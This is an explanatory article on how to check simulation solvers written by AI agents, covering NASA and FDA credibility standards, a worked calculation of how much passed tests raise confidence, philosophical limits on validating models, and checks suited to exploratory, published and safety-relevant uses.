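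NASA's current standard, NASA-STD-7009B, uses a grid with five levels of consequence and five levels of influence. Influence is highest when the simulation is the only information available, and lowest when there is ample test data from the real system. Each square is red, yellow or green. A project in a red square is a clear candidate for meeting all of the standard's requirements. In a yellow square, managers decide with NASA's technical authority whether to apply the standard, and in a green one there is no critical reason to apply it.

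If the worst consequence is negligible, the square is green even when the simulation is the only evidence. If someone could die or suffer permanent disability, no square is green, and three of the five are red. Testing the physical part moves a project toward yellow because the decision then depends less on the simulation.

NASA also grades validation from 0 to 4. Level 1 requires only that the problem is clear and the equations suit it. Level 2 requires agreement with measurements on a representative system. Level 3 requires agreement with measurements on the real system in a representative environment, and level 4 requires it in the actual environment over the whole range of operation. The blood pump study tested its procedure on a different pump, so it could support at most level 2 for the new pump.

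### Do the standards cover AI-written code?

None of these standards has specific rules for AI-written code. None of the 11 documents on verification and validation in ASME's March 2026 list is about such code. The FDA guidance covers physics-based models and excludes standalone machine-learning models. It applies to a physics simulation regardless of who wrote the program, so the manufacturer must provide the same evidence for an agent's code as for an engineer's.

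The AI section of NASA's handbook mainly covers AI models that make the predictions themselves, and it excludes generative AI tools. It does say that when AI automates part of the work on a simulation, the assessment needs to address how this affects credibility. NASA's separate rules for software also count "auto-generated code" as software. These provisions require NASA's engineers to consider the use of an agent, but they don't specify any extra test.

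An FDA draft on AI in decisions about drugs takes a similar approach to risk, combining the AI model's influence with the consequences of a wrong decision, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. But the draft concerns AI models whose output serves as evidence, which is a different problem from AI-written solvers.

The standards are also written for people with more expertise than many users of generated code have. V&V 40 is for practitioners who already know the terminology, and it has no method for crediting the modeller's skill. NASA expects users to understand the equations being solved, and its handbook starts code verification with an inspection of the program's structure. Someone who took the equations from a textbook and checked every term can partly meet the requirement to understand them. The inspection needs someone who can read the code, although Roache does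 not count reading as verification.

### What a passed test is worth

A simple calculation shows how much a passed test should raise confidence in a code. Suppose that 87% of such codes are right, which is about the rate of the best program writer in the study by Hamdi and colleagues. A test accepts every correct code and catches 90% of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 codes, 870 are right and pass. Of the 130 faulty codes, 117 fail and 13 pass. The chance that a code is right, given that it passed, is therefore

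870 / (870 + 13) = 98.5%

A second test that misses the same faults adds nothing, because all 13 faulty codes pass it too. If the second test is independent and also catches 90% of faulty codes, only 1.3 remain on average, and the chance that a code passing both tests is correct rises to 99.85%.

| Evidence | Chance that the code is right |
|---|---|
| No test | 87% |
| Pass on a test that catches 90% of faulty codes | 98.5% |
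| Pass on a second test with the same blind spots | 98.5% |
| Pass on a second test that catches half of what the first missed | 99.3% |
| Pass on a second, independent test that catches 90% | 99.85% |
| Pass on one test that catches 90%, when only half of such codes are right | 90.9% |
| Pass on one test that catches one faulty code in seven | 88.6% |

False alarms hardly affect the value of a pass. If the test also rejects 5% of correct codes, a code that passes still has a 98.5% chance of being right. False alarms matter more when a code fails. Without them, a failure would prove that the code is wrong, but at a 5% rate, 27% of the codes that fail are right.

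The user can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the test on codes known to be correct, but the other inputs are rarely known. The 87% comes from a particular set of engineering tasks, and the same models almost always failed the hardest of them. Planting errors roughly shows how many faults a test catches, but real faults can be harder to find. The table's last row uses the rate at which one set of Ning and colleagues' checks caught real faults. The overlap between two tests is probably the least known input, because measuring it requires a collection of real faults that got past the first test.

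The calculation is therefore better for comparing checks than for producing a number to publish. By this calculation, a second test that works differently from the first is more useful than ten more tests of the same kind. For example, a manufactured-solution test could be followed by a residual check that uses values from the specification.

It also covers only the code. If the user is 90% sure that the equations fit the real system, and this is independent of whether the code is right, the chance that both are right is 88.7% after the first test and 89.9% after the second. At that point, a measurement is more useful than another test of the program.

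### Can anyone show that a model is true?

In 1994, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* that nobody can verify (show to be true) or validate a numerical model of a natural system. Natural systems are open, so a model of one always depends on things that nobody has fully measured. A groundwater model, for example, depends on how easily water flows through rock that nobody has drilled.

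They also argue that although a true model's predictions will match the data, a match does not show that the model is true, because a different model might match equally well or two errors might cancel. For the rod, the tuned equation and the equation with heat loss fitted the same measurements, and on the coarse grid the error from the wrong conductivity nearly cancelled the discretisation error.

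Oreskes and colleagues accept that observations can confirm a model, but only ever partially. The more numerous and varied the matching observations, the more likely the model is to be sound. They think such models are most useful for guiding further study and challenging what people already believe.

Durán and Formanek ask instead when someone is justified in believing a simulation's results, and they require a reliable process rather than proof that the model is true. The two positions are partly compatible, since people can be justified in believing something they cannot prove. They conflict more when the prediction goes beyond the data. Durán and Formanek count validation as evidence of reliability, but a process that was reliable for short rods may be unreliable for long ones, and its success rate on short rods would not show this. Oreskes and colleagues have the stronger case there,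 but their argument is weaker for a rod in a laboratory, where an engineer can measure the material, control the temperature of the ends and repeat the experiment at the length that matters. NASA's definition of validation is also more modest than the one Oreskes and colleagues criticize, because it concerns how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses.

### Does a model's record count?

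An AI model's record on other codes is evidence about a new one, but philosophers have long pointed out that judging a belief by the process that produced it is difficult, because any single result can be assigned to many processes with different success rates. For example, an agent's new solver for a bending plate could be judged by the AI model's success rate on all problems, on engineering problems, or on plate-bending problems. In the study by Hamdi and colleagues, the overall rate might be high and the plate-bending rate close to zero.

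The record should therefore replace the 87% as the starting figure in the calculation, and it should come from problems as similar as possible to the user's. A user could build such a record by having the agent solve related problems with known answers, but this takes many problems. A model that is right only 55% of the time would solve five in a row about one time in 20. The user would need 22 successes in a row to rule out a success rate below 87% with the usual 95% confidence. A new version of the model would need a new record.

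*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* argues that modern machine learning models are too large for their designers to guarantee good behaviour in advance, so physicists have to test them after training and establish where the models are reliable. For simulation code, the track record of the whole procedure, including the checks, is more useful than that of the model alone. If an agent's solvers have regularly been correct after passing a manufactured-solution test, a refinement study and a residual check, that is a good reason to trust the next one that passes all three.

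### Three users

People could use the same rod code to get a quick look at a temperature profile, publish a result, or design a heater that could start a fire.

| | Exploratory plot | Published result | Safety-relevant part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | Parameters against the specification, units, bounds, a heat balance with the specified k, one finer grid | All of these, plus a manufactured solution on three grids, an error estimate for the actual result, an independent residual check and a comparison with measurements if the claim is about a real system | All of these, plus an independent repeat of the calculation and tests of the real part, with criteria set in advance |
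| What to record | The specification, the program and the word "exploratory" on the plot | The dated specification, the program's fingerprint, the AI model and its version, every test including failures, the grids, the error estimate and the range of the measurements | All of this, plus the question, the consequences of a wrong answer, the known limitations and who approved the result |
| When to call a specialist | When someone wants to base a decision on the plot | Before submission, or earlier if a number has no source, the error stops falling or the measurements disagree | Before the work starts |

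If the assumptions above hold, about one in 68 codes that pass one good test is still wrong. That error rate is tolerable for a plot meant only to suggest what to try next. The main danger is that a colleague later puts the plot to a more serious use, such as in a talk or a budget request. NASA's standard requires people to compare each proposed use of a model with the uses its developers allowed. Labeling the plot "exploratory" takes almost no effort and lets colleagues make the same comparison.

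A published result needs more because other people will build on it without repeating the checks. The researcher should publish the code and tests, and state plainly that an agent wrote the solver. A paper about a mathematical model that makes no claim about a real rod does not need an experiment. If the paper does make a claim about a real rod and no measurements exist, the researcher should say that the code is verified but the model is not validated. The specialist's review can be brief, but it should cover the choice of equations as well as the tests, because checks of the code will not detect a missing term such as the heat loss.

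A user who cannot derive the heater's equations should not decide whether the evidence is enough. A qualified engineer has to take responsibility for that decision, and in regulated fields the law may require it. It would usually be better to run the main calculation in an established program and use the agent's code as a cross-check, though the engineer would still have to check the input file and the grid. The decision should also rest on evidence other than the simulation.

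Pathmanathan recommends comparing the prediction with the safety threshold when judging whether the evidence is adequate. The margin between them matters as much as the error in the prediction. Suppose the corrected rod simulation gives 0.95 with a total uncertainty of 0.03. If the insulation fails at 1.5, even the original equation without heat loss would have led to the right decision. If it fails at 0.97, the simulation cannot show that the heater is safe, and the engineer has to redesign the heater or measure the temperature more accurately.
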